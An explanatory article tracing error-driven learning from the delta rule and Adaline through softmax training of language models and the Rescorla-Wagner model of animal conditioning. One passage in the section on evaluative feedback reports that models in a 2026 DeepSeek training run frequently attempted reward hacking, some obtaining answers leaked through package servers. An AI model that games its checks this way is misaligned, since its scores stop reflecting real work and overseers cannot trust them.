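# Error-driven training signals in neural networks: from the delta rule to large language models

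## What a training signal is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a modern network, a training program sets the weights. It runs the network on an example, measures something about the result, changes the weights slightly, and moves on to the next example. The training signal is what the program measures, such as how far the network's answer was from a correct one or what score it received.

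One of the oldest training signals is the difference between the correct answer and the network's answer. The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, changes each weight in proportion to this difference multiplied by the input on that weight. Backpropagation later extended the rule to networks with many layers, and developers now use backpropagation to train almost every large AI model, including the language models behind chatbots.

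### One weight update

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take from the distance in kilometres and the number of parcels. A very small network is enough. It multiplies the distance by one weight and the number of parcels by another, then outputs the sum of the results.

Let the weights stand at 3 and 1, and let the first delivery be one parcel over 2 kilometres. The output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 minutes. In fact the delivery took 10. That 10 is the target, the output that training treats as correct for this input, and the error signal is target minus output, or 3 minutes. ("Treats as correct" is meant literally. If the courier's watch ran fast, training would pull the weights towards the wrong number just as firmly.)

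A loss is a single number that measures how bad the output is. Half the squared error is a common choice for a task like this one, and here it comes to 4.5. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. With this loss, each rate equals minus the error times the input on that weight: −3 × 2 = −6 for the distance weight and −3 × 1 = −3 for the parcel weight. Both rates are negative, so the loss falls as either weight rises. The distance weight's rate is larger in magnitude because its input is larger, so the same small change in weight moves the output further.

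Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate controls the size of the step. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 3.6 and 1.3, the prediction for the same delivery rises to 8.5 minutes, and the error halves. At 0.4, the prediction would rise to 13 minutes, overshooting the target by as much as it originally fell short.

A second delivery, of three parcels over 1 kilometre, took 5 minutes. The original weights predict 6, so the error is −1 and the rates are 1 for distance and 3 for parcels. Training programs usually process a group of examples, called a batch, and change the weights once using the average gradient. Averaged over the two deliveries, the gradient is −2.5 for distance and 0 for parcels, because the two parcel rates are equal and opposite. After one step at 0.1, the average loss drops from 2.5 to about 1.95, although the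 prediction for the second delivery gets slightly worse. Wollowski (2024) explains in a set of course slides, *Large Language Models*, that averaging is used because the weights may fluctuate when items are processed one at a time.

Industrial training repeats this loop at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training of a model with 552 billion parameters (here, weights) in its main body. Each batch held 100.6 million tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads, and the whole run covered 45 trillion tokens, or roughly 447,000 updates. The learning rate rose to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until 28 trillion tokens, and then declined to a tenth of that rate.

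The courier example leaves out the optimizer, called Muon, that DeepSeek used for the weight matrices inside the network's layers. Muon blends each gradient with those of earlier batches, and DeepSeek then rescaled every update matrix to a standard size. The errors still determine which way the weights move, but the overall size of a step no longer follows the size of the error as it does in the delta rule.

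### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary whose size the model's designers choose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six openly released models. Five have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the smallest model has one of 64,256. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the team gave the smallest model a window of 40,000 tokens at a stage where the others had 32,000.

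For the next position in a text, the network outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes everything positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes everything add up to 1:

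probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

After the text "The kettle is", a model with a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "boiling", "on" and "purple", might give them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always e times as probable. No token's probability is ever exactly zero, and "purple" stays at 9 percent until training lowers it.

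To generate text, a program samples a token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the longer text. Wollowski describes this loop. Generation alone does not change the trained weights. To train the model, the program also needs a target.

If the next token in the original text is "on", the target is a probability of 1 for "on" and 0 for the other two tokens. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, here −ln 0.24, or about 1.41. In terms of the logits, this loss is ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the logit of the correct token. Its derivative with respect to any logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, which is output minus target. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the error signals on the three logits are −0.67 for "boiling", +0.76 for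 "on" and −0.09 for "purple". This is the same subtraction as in the courier's network, done once for each token in the vocabulary, even though the loss is different and the outputs are now probabilities.

### Instructive and evaluative feedback

Both examples so far had a known right answer. Feedback of this kind is called instructive because it gives the correct output, regardless of what the network produced. For example, the delivery took 10 minutes whether the network predicted 7 or 70.

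Now suppose the courier firm keeps no delivery times and only collects customers' ratings of its estimates. The estimate of 7 minutes gets 6 out of 10. This feedback is evaluative, meaning that it only scores the answer given. The rating does not show whether 7 was too high or too low, so there is no target from which to subtract the estimate. Nor does it show whether 6 is a poor rating, because that depends on what other estimates would have received. The firm can only find out by trying other estimates, such as 8 minutes, and comparing their ratings. A system that learns from evaluative feedback therefore has to explore, unlike one that learns from instructive feedback.

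Next-token targets give a language model much more information than a score does. Each position in the text yields one error per logit, which is 250,624 errors in most of the K2 models, and an answer of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand such targets. A score for the same answer may be a single number that does not show which tokens deserve the credit.

Evaluative feedback is useful because checking an answer can be far easier than writing one. DeepSeek defines each practice task for its models as a problem, an environment to work in and a verification system. For a programming task, the checks include tests that fail before the work starts and should pass afterwards, and tests that already pass and should continue to. Nobody has to specify the program token by token, and a solution that no engineer had thought of can get the top score.

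A model can also get the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports frequent attempts at this, and in some cases the models obtained answers that had leaked through the servers that supply software packages.

A network's feedback comes from labels, the data itself, or rewards. Labels are answers that a person or another model supplies for training, such as a category for a photograph or an example reply to a customer's question. In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data, such as the next token of a text, and has the network predict it, so no one needs to annotate anything. Rewards are scores that human judges, another model or an automatic check give to what the network did. Labels and hidden parts of the data are instructive feedback, and rewards are evaluative feedback.

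In practice, the distinction between labels and the data itself has become less clear. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pretraining data are synthetic text from the team's own pipelines, and one of the datasets consists of instruction-following examples in the style of a later training stage. DeepSeek filtered out machine-written text that added little information. "The data itself" can thus mean text that people wrote for each other or text that a laboratory made for a model to imitate, and the weight update is computed the same way in both cases.

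### The order of training in 2026

Large language models are usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and papers, and acquires most of its knowledge and its general command of language. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model reads example requests and learns to reproduce a good reply to each, token by token. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers or works through tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more probable. The standard method is the policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of sampled outputs according to their reward. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) likewise describes pretraining as self-supervised and SFT as training on labelled pairs of instruction and response.

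Pretraining and SFT are similar. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares their objectives, and both maximize a sum of log probabilities of the next token given the tokens before it. The sum covers the whole text in pretraining but only the answer in SFT, where the request serves as context and produces no error of its own. The learning rule is the same, but the targets come from a different source. The amount of data also differs. For its largest model, the K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and 330 billion in SFT, about 2 percent as many.

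The technical reports of 2026 mostly support this order. DeepSeek calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning "the standard paradigm", and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with pretraining, SFT and then a short stage of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek adds a further stage, on-policy distillation. The model being trained writes its own answers (hence "on-policy"), and stronger "teacher" models supply target probabilities for the tokens in them. DeepSeek introduced this stage in its previous generation of models, where, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it fully replaced a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The final run for V4.1-Flash used more than 40 teachers and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary. The feedback is instructive, as in SFT, but it applies to the model's own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. The kind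 of feedback and the source of the training text can therefore vary independently, but a comparison of SFT with RL usually changes both.

The three-stage order is also a convention of the field, not a mathematical requirement. *K2-Horizon* adds a "mid-training" stage, which keeps the next-token objective but uses about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text and much longer documents. The team then went straight to reinforcement learning. It trained five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged their weights, and only then applied SFT to repair the remaining weaknesses. Its smallest model alternated between rewards for mathematics and rewards for code and finished with distillation instead of SFT.

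Whatever their order, the training stages all use gradients to change the same weights. For a single layer with a known target, the change is error times input. A trained language model has many layers, gets most of its targets from unlabelled text, and in its later stages learns from scores that contain no target. How much of this learning does "error times input" still explain, and what does each kind of feedback add or leave out?

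## The delta rule for a single layer, 1949–1969

Between 1949 and 1960, researchers proposed several learning rules for a single artificial neuron, or unit, including "error times input". Hebb's rule, the perceptron rule and the delta rule all multiply the input on a weight by a second quantity, which differs between the rules.

Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, suggested in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The usual formula for his idea multiplies the activity at the two ends of a connection and does not include a correct answer. *The Hebbian-LMS Learning Algorithm* describes Hebbian learning as unsupervised and Widrow and Hoff's rule as supervised.

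Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, and Widrow and Hoff at Stanford all worked with threshold units. Such a unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a sum, s. Its output, y, is +1 if s is above zero and −1 otherwise. Each training example also has a target, t, which is +1 or −1. Rosenblatt's rule computes the error after the threshold, by comparing t with y, while Widrow and Hoff's rule computes it before the threshold, by comparing t with s. Widrow and Lehr (1990) recount in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that the two rules were developed independently in 1959. Both appeared in print in 1960, Rosenblatt's a few months earlier.

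Suppose both weights start at 0, the inputs are 1 and 2, the target is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1. The table shows what happens when this one example is presented repeatedly.

| Rule | Change in weight i | Sum s at each presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb, with the output held at the target | η × t × xᵢ | 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Perceptron | η × ½(t − y) × xᵢ | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Widrow–Hoff (delta rule) | η × (t − s) × xᵢ | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |

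The first step is the same under every rule. The quantity that multiplies the input is 1 in each case, so the weights move to 0.1 and 0.2 and the sum becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. The perceptron rule then makes no further changes, because 0.5 is above zero and the output is already correct. Under the delta rule, the error is still 0.5, so the next change is half as large as the first. Each later change is half the previous one, and the sum approaches the target of 1. The Hebbian rule adds the same amount at every step, whether or not the output is correct, so the sum passes the target and keeps growing.

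(Holding the output at the target is a kindness to Hebb's rule here. If a unit without a threshold used its own sum instead, weights of zero would stay at zero forever, and a sum that started at 0.5 would grow by half at every step.)

### Deriving the rule from squared error

Because Widrow and Hoff took the error before the threshold, their rule follows from a few lines of calculus. The loss for one example is half the squared error, as it was for the courier firm:

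E = ½(t − s)², with s = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

Changing weight i by a small amount changes s by xᵢ times that amount, so by the chain rule

∂E/∂wᵢ = −(t − s) xᵢ

A step of gradient descent is therefore

Δwᵢ = η (t − s) xᵢ

The ½ only cancels the 2 from differentiating the square. Widrow and Hoff (1960) left it out in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, so their derivative is −2 times the error times the input. The learning rate can absorb the 2.

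The same derivation fails for the perceptron's error. The output y jumps from −1 to +1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes the number of mistakes, so gradient descent on that number would leave the weights unchanged.

The derivation above covers only one example, but training should reduce the error over all of them. For a unit of this kind, the average squared error is a quadratic function of the weights. With two weights it is shaped like a bowl, usually with a single lowest point, and it has no higher local minima where training could get stuck. Computing the exact slope would require averaging over the whole training set before every weight change. Widrow and Hoff instead used the slope for a single example. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, and the machine has to store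 only the weights.

Widrow and Lehr recall that the rule had existed for several months as a way of cancelling errors before anyone found that it was gradient descent on the mean squared error. It got the name LMS, for least mean squares, only after that discovery.

Widrow and Hoff built a machine called Adaline, for "adaptive linear", to demonstrate the delta rule. It was about the size of a lunch pail. An operator set a pattern on a 4 × 4 array of toggle switches, each of which supplied +1 or −1, and set the target on another switch. Adaline had 17 weights, one for each of the 16 pattern switches and one for a constant input that moved the threshold, and the operator adjusted each weight with a dial. Widrow and Hoff wrote that the training procedure "requires no thought on the part of the operator", who read the error from a meter, turned each dial far enough to remove one seventeenth of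 the error, and went on to the next pattern.

### How fast the weights settle

In the worked example each step halves the error, and the reason is simple. One update adds η(t − s)xᵢ to each weight, and each weight then multiplies xᵢ again, so the sum rises by η(t − s) times the squared length of the input (the sum of the squares of its components). The new error is therefore

(1 − η|x|²) × the old error

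Here |x|² is 1² + 2² = 5, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A learning rate of 0.2 would remove the whole error in one step. At 0.4 the factor is −1, and the sum would alternate between 0 and 2 forever. The courier's forecast overshot by exactly as much as it had fallen short for the same reason. Any higher rate makes the error grow. Widrow and Lehr give the stable range of η|x|² as 0 to 2 and the practical range as 0.1 to 1. Adaline's operator removed the full error every time, which corresponds to η|x|² = 1.

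Widrow and Lehr state that, with many different examples, the weights converge "for most practical purposes" if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the average squared length of the inputs. The qualification is necessary because, according to a proof they cite by Horowitz and Senne, the weights can become unstable at a third of that limit for some normally distributed inputs.

Even within the limit, learning can be slow for some weights. Suppose a unit has two inputs that are nearly always equal, such as readings from two thermometers in the same room. Their sum varies a lot, but their difference barely changes. The unit soon learns the total weight to give the two readings, but it learns slowly how to divide that weight between them because it gets little evidence about the division.

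On average, each update multiplies the remaining distance to the best weights along a given direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the average square of the input along that direction, here the scaled sum or the scaled difference. (More precisely, the directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs, and λ is the eigenvalue. The average square equals the variance only if the inputs average zero.) Suppose λ is 1 for the sum and 0.01 for the difference. At a learning rate of 0.5, the distance along the sum halves with every update. The distance along the difference falls by only half a percent, so halving it takes about 138 updates. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold would fix the slow learning along the difference but make the weights diverge along the sum, because the direction with the largest λ limits the learning rate for all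 directions.

The choice of units can create the same problem. If the courier firm recorded distance in metres instead of kilometres, the distance input would be a thousand times larger and its square a million times larger. The learning rate would have to fall accordingly, so the weight on the number of parcels would barely change.

Widrow and Lehr describe a version of the rule that divides each update by |x|², the squared length of the input. In experiments, it converged faster than the original rule at the same level of noise in the weights when the eigenvalues λ of the input correlation matrix were very unequal. It can also settle on slightly different weights, because the division makes long inputs count for less.

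Noise also limits the delta rule, because each example pulls the weights towards its own answer, and at a fixed learning rate they never quite settle. Widrow and Hoff calculated that if the operator removes the whole error on every new pattern, the mean squared error stays about 50 percent above the lowest achievable value. By their formula, removing half the error each time would cut the excess to 25 percent but double the learning time. This trade-off is a reason to lower the learning rate late in a run, as DeepSeek did.

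Training on a small set of patterns also increases error, which Widrow and Hoff measured on noisy letters. They drew X, T, C and J on a 3 × 3 grid and made 100 patterns by introducing errors in ten percent of the squares. The best weights they could find, after slow training on all 100, still misclassified 12. They then trained on only ten patterns chosen at random and tested on the full hundred. Four runs gave 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors, or 23 on average. Their theory predicted 100 percent more errors than the best weights made, a figure obtained by dividing the number of weights by the number of training patterns. The measured excess was about 92 percent. Four runs that vary this much are weak evidence for a formula, though Widrow and Hoff also reported an extensive series of simulations that agreed with it. They advised using several times as many patterns as inputs.

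### Minimal disturbance

A unit stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so correcting its response to one pattern can worsen its response to another. Widrow and Lehr hold that the delta rule, the perceptron rule and backpropagation all rest on the principle that training should reduce the error on the current pattern "with minimal disturbance to responses already learned." They call this the minimal disturbance principle and say that it led to LMS.

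The delta rule follows the principle because it changes the weights in the direction of the input. In the first step of the worked example, the sum had to rise by 0.5 for the input (1, 2). Adding 0.5 to the first weight alone would achieve this, as would adding 0.25 to the second weight alone. The delta rule adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second, a change with a length of about 0.22, and no shorter change achieves the same correction.

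Each of these changes also affects the unit's response to a different input, (2, −1). Changing only the first weight shifts the sum for that input by 1, changing only the second shifts it by −0.25, and the delta rule's change shifts it by 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. In general, the delta rule shifts the sum for another input in proportion to that input's overlap with the current one, meaning the sum of the products of their corresponding components, which is zero here.

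The guarantee holds only on average. For the input (1, 0), changing the second weight alone would have left the sum unchanged, while the delta rule shifts it by 0.1. Similar inputs with different targets will always interfere with each other. Widrow and Hoff saw this on Adaline. After the operator corrected the second pattern, the error on the first would be small but not necessarily zero. The remedy was to go through the patterns repeatedly.

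### What a single layer cannot do

A layer with several outputs is a set of separate units, each with its own weights, so it cannot compute any output that a single unit cannot.

A threshold unit with two inputs changes its output along the straight line w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0, where w₀ is the weight on the constant input. The unit outputs +1 for inputs on one side of the line and −1 for inputs on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. A task is linearly separable if such a boundary can divide its inputs correctly.

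Two inputs that can each be +1 or −1 have four combinations, so there are 16 ways to assign an output of +1 or −1 to them. A single unit can produce 14 of these. The exceptions are exclusive-or, which is +1 when the inputs differ, and its opposite, which is +1 when they match. The second is impossible because w₀ would have to be both positive and negative. The matching inputs require w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₀ − w₁ − w₂ > 0, which add to 2w₀ > 0. The differing inputs require w₀ + w₁ − w₂ < 0 and w₀ − w₁ + w₂ < 0, which add to 2w₀ < 0.

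On a task such as exclusive-or, the delta rule drives all the weights toward zero. Averaged over the four input combinations, the target has no correlation with either input or with the constant, so the mean squared error is lowest when every weight is zero and the weighted sum is therefore always zero. The perceptron rule never stops changing the weights on such a task, and Widrow and Lehr note that it often fails to reach a low-error solution even where one exists.

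On separable tasks, the perceptron rule has the advantage because it is guaranteed to find a correct boundary. The delta rule may miss it, because squared error also penalizes answers that are right by too wide a margin. For example, suppose a unit has a single input with the values 0, 1, 2 and 10 and targets of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 is correct. But the weights with the lowest squared error give the input 2 a sum of about −0.22, which is on the wrong side, because a line steep enough to classify it correctly would overshoot the target at 10.

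How much can one unit learn by rote? Thomas Cover and R. J. Brown answered this in separate dissertations in 1964, in which they assigned random targets to random patterns. On average a unit can absorb about twice as many patterns as it has weights. With N patterns and W weights, the probability that a suitable boundary exists is

2¹⁻ᴺ × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, W−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three weights and four patterns give (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 7/8, which is the same as 14 out of 16. When there are twice as many patterns as weights, the probability is exactly one half. For Adaline's 17 weights this means about 34 random patterns. Up to 17 patterns a solution is certain, provided that the patterns do not line up in special ways, which patterns made of +1s and −1s sometimes do.

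Real patterns are not random, so a unit can often generalize from some to others and classify far more of them than this limit. Widrow and Lehr argue that the limit is "in a sense a strength," because a unit that could fit any assignment of targets would also fit accidental patterns in the training data. Their argument is reasonable for roughly linear tasks, but it does not help with a task like exclusive-or, where more training examples bring the unit no closer to an answer.

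A designer can get around this limit by adding inputs. With the product x₁x₂ as a third input, the matching task needs only one weight, because the product is +1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ match. But the designer has to know which products to include. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a first layer of fixed, randomly connected units that served a similar purpose, and only the unit after them learned.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed machines of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They asked what a single learning unit can compute when each fixed unit feeding it takes input from only a limited number of image points. One task was deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. With any fixed limit on the number of points per unit, the machine cannot do this for images of every size.

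According to the 1989 magazine column *Programming Paradigms*, their critique was so effective that when someone found a learning algorithm for several layers, nobody took it seriously at first. A columnist's recollection is weak evidence about a whole field, and Widrow and Lehr give a more technical reason why their own laboratory changed direction.

### Why Widrow's group turned to signal processing

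Widrow and Hoff knew about the limit of linear separability from the start. In their 1960 report, they proposed networks of Adalines to overcome it, but they badly underestimated how hard these would be to train, predicting "adaption problems of no greater difficulty" than those of single units.

The group did build networks, called Madalines, for "many Adalines". One machine of the early 1960s had 1,000 weights. The first layer learned, but the second was a fixed logic device, such as a majority vote. Two Adalines feeding a fixed AND device were enough for the matching task. Because the second layer was fixed, the training procedure could work out which first-layer units had contributed to a mistake. Suppose that five units vote, three output −1 and the target is +1. One of the three has to change. The procedure again follows minimal disturbance and picks the unit whose sum is closest to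 zero, since it needs the smallest change in its weights.

The delta rule needs a target for each unit, but in a network with two learning layers, only the output units have one. The right output for a unit in the earlier layer, called a hidden unit, depends on how the later weights use it, and those weights are changing too. A single Adaline avoided the threshold's flat derivative by measuring the error before the threshold, but this cannot help a hidden unit, which has no target to compare with its sum. The Stanford group also could not use calculus to trace the final error back through the network, because every path from a hidden unit to the output passed through a threshold, and a small change in a threshold's input usually leaves its output unchanged. Widrow and Lehr write that backpropagation never occurred to early researchers in the 1960s, largely because they used almost nothing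 but hard thresholds. After its attempts to train several adaptive layers failed, the Stanford group moved to adaptive filters.

An adaptive filter is an Adaline without the threshold, whose inputs are the latest samples of a signal. Widrow and Winter (1988), in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, describe its use in recording a fetus's heartbeat. Electrodes on the mother's abdomen pick up both hearts, while electrodes on her chest pick up only hers. The filter takes the chest signal as its input and the abdominal signal as its target. Because the two hearts beat independently, it can learn to predict only the mother's part of the target, so the remaining error is the fetal heartbeat, which is the signal the doctor wants.

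The rule spread through telecommunications in modems and in echo cancellers for long-distance calls, and Stanford News' *Bernard Widrow, pioneer of adaptive neural networks, dies at 95* (2025) also mentions mobile phones. A modem has to separate pulses of +1 and −1 that blur together on the telephone line, and it has no copy of the original message to use as a target. Robert Lucky of Bell Labs had the filter use its own thresholded output instead. According to Widrow and Winter, at least nine in ten of these outputs are correct even before training, so the average weight adjustment is in the right direction despite occasional wrong targets. The targets then become more accurate as the weights improve. A modem with such a filter could send about four times as much data over the same line with the same reliability.

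## The same rule as a theory of animal learning, 1969–1997

While engineers were building the delta rule into modems, psychologists were looking for a rule to describe how animals learn to predict events. Their main method was classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs. An experimenter presents a neutral cue, such as a bell, and then something that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. After several pairings, the animal responds to the cue alone.

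Early theories held that a cue and an outcome only had to occur together for an animal to learn the association, as Gluck and Bower (1988) recount in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*. Hebb's rule also depends only on this pairing.

### Blocking

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University, found a case in which repeatedly pairing a cue with a shock taught an animal almost nothing about the cue. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin divided the presses during the cue by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing during the cue.

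One group of rats received 16 pairings of a noise with the shock, then eight in which a light accompanied the noise. When Kamin presented the light alone, their median ratio was 0.45. Rats that received only the eight pairings with both cues had a ratio of 0.05, so they had learned to fear the light, although both groups had seen it followed by a shock equally often. A third group, which received 24 pairings with the noise and had never seen the light before the test, had a ratio of 0.44, almost the same as the first group's. Kamin called the effect blocking, and he also obtained it with the light and noise swapped.

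Kamin first guessed that the rats did not notice the light because they were attending to the noise. But when the light was first added, the median ratio among 153 rats trained on the noise rose from 0.02 to 0.15. No shock had yet followed the combination, so the rats must have noticed the light itself. Kamin proposed instead that a shock causes learning only if it surprises the animal.

He tested this by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light first appeared. The light's ratio fell to 0.14, so most of the blocking had gone. A strong shock alone did not prevent blocking, since rats that received 4 milliamperes throughout still had a ratio of 0.36.

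### One error for all the cues

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, both at Yale, turned surprise into a formula. They presented it at McMaster in May 1969, with Kamin among the participants, according to Siegel and Allan (1996) in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, and published it in 1972. For each cue i that is present on a trial, the change in its associative strength V is

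ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

Here αᵢ is the salience of the cue (how noticeable it is), β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, or 0 if the outcome does not occur. λ is the target and the sum is the output. The sum covers all the cues present, so the same error changes the strength of each one.

In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule was nearly identical to Widrow and Hoff's, and they repeated the point in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987). Associative strengths correspond to weights, and a cue is an input of 1 when present and 0 when absent. A more salient cue can be a larger input. The main difference is that Rescorla and Wagner allowed β to be larger when the outcome occurs than when it does not, whereas the delta rule has one learning rate for both. Sutton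 and Barto found the match unsurprising because prediction places similar demands on animals and engineered devices.

Suppose a light and a tone are equally salient, λ is 1 and the learning rate αβ is 0.1. The table shows what happens when the two cues appear together before the usual outcome, after three kinds of earlier training.

| Earlier training | Strengths of light and tone at the start | First error | After one trial | In the end |
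|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light alone | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each cue alone | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first row shows blocking. The light already predicts the outcome fully, so there is no error to drive learning about the tone. Without the earlier training, the two cues share the prediction. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error. Psychologists call it cue competition when one predictor removes the error and so stops another from being learned. This requires only that the predictors share an error, and deep networks can show it too.

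If each cue instead had its own error, λ − Vᵢ, the tone's associative strength would rise to 1 whatever the light predicted, and there would be no blocking.

The last row shows overexpectation. When two cues that each predict one outcome are presented together, the model predicts two outcomes, but only one arrives. The error is negative, so both cues lose strength even though the usual outcome follows them every time. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla found this loss. The result supports the model more strongly than blocking does, because a rat that ignored redundant cues would show blocking but would have no reason to unlearn two good predictors.

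Kamin's other results mostly fit the rule too. If training stops when the first cue has reached 0.6, an error of 0.4 remains, and an equally salient second cue gains half of it, ending at 0.2. This matches Kamin's finding that blocking grew smoothly with the amount of earlier training. A stronger shock raises λ and so creates a new error, which explains why the rats learned about the light when the shock was larger.

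The rule fits one of Kamin's results less well. Rats that had been through the blocking procedure later learned about the light slightly faster than rats that had never seen it. Kamin attributed the whole advantage to the first trial with both cues, because seven more such trials added nothing. A small error left over from the earlier training could explain some learning on that trial, but at an ordinary learning rate the error would shrink gradually, so the later trials should have added some learning too.

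The values of 0.5 are also strengths inside the model, not measurements of behaviour. Kamin's rats almost stopped pressing the lever when the light came on, even if the light had been trained together with the noise. To compare the model with behaviour, Gluck and Bower assume only that a greater strength produces a stronger response, so most tests of the model concern which cue is stronger, not how much stronger it is.

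Strengths can also become negative. If food follows a light except when a tone accompanies it, the light's strength approaches 1 and the tone's approaches −1. The tone then signals that food will not come, and the light and tone together predict no food.

The experimental box itself can act as a cue. Rescorla had found in 1968 that a tone gains little strength if shocks are just as likely without it, even though tone and shock often coincide. The model explains this without requiring the animal to compare the probabilities of shock with and without the tone. The box is always present and comes to predict the shocks, so little error is left to strengthen the tone.

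### Students diagnosing patients

Gluck and Bower asked whether people learn by the same rule. Nineteen students each read the charts of 250 imaginary patients and diagnosed each patient with one of two invented diseases. Every patient had at least one of four symptoms. After each choice, the students saw the correct diagnosis. One disease was three times as common as the other.

The critical symptom appeared in 60 percent of charts generated for the rare disease and 20 percent of those for the common one (slightly more in practice, because the program discarded patients with no symptoms). Since the common disease was three times as frequent, a patient with the symptom was equally likely to have either disease. Someone who remembered cases and counted them should therefore estimate the chance of each disease at 50 percent.

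Under the delta rule, with a target of +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one, the weight on the critical symptom instead settles at 0.43, in favour of the rare disease. Patients with the common disease who had this symptom usually had others too, which took much of the credit for predicting that disease. In patients with the rare disease, the critical symptom more often appeared by itself and got the credit. The students' average estimate for the rare disease was 67 percent, significantly above 50.

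This result could also have arisen without cue competition. A patient with only the critical symptom had a 67 percent chance of the rare disease, so students who took the question to be about such patients would have given the right answer. A third experiment makes this explanation less likely, because every patient in it had four symptoms, and Gluck and Bower report that its results again favoured the delta rule.

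The students' diagnoses of complete charts gave the rule less support. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with their choices in the last 50 trials, but the true probability of the rare disease for each combination of symptoms correlated more closely, at 0.99. The evidence for the delta rule therefore comes from judgements about single symptoms. David Shanks later obtained similar results in experiments with more control conditions.

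### Recovery, familiar cues and absent cues

By the 1990s psychologists had collected many results that the model could not explain. The best known concerns extinction, in which the experimenter keeps presenting a trained cue without the outcome. In the model, the error is then negative and the cue's strength falls back to 0, as if the animal had never learned. But after a rest, the animal's response often returns without further training. Some of the original learning must have survived, and the model cannot represent it because it stores only one number per cue, which extinction has returned to 0.

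The model also fails to explain why an animal that has often heard a tone with no consequence learns more slowly when the tone later predicts food. In the model, the early presentations have no effect, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing, so the error is 0.

The rule also makes a wrong prediction about negative cues. If a tone with a strength of −1 sounds alone and nothing follows, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, so the tone's strength should gradually return to 0. Gluck and Bower note that experiments have not found this.

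The delta rule also cannot change the weight on an absent cue, because that cue's input is 0, but people do revise their beliefs about absent cues. Suppose a light and a tone together precede a reward, and later the light alone precedes it. Many people then expect less from the tone, although they have not heard it since. This is called backward blocking because the training order is the reverse of Kamin's.

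Dayan and Kakade (2000), in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, account for backward blocking with a Kalman filter, a method of statistical estimation that tracks how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. Its update is

Δw = Cx / (x·Cx + τ²) × (r − w·x)

where w is the list of weights, x the inputs, r the reward and τ² the variance of the noise in the reward. The matrix C holds the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The last factor is the usual error. If the product Cx always points in the same direction as x, the update has the direction of the delta rule.

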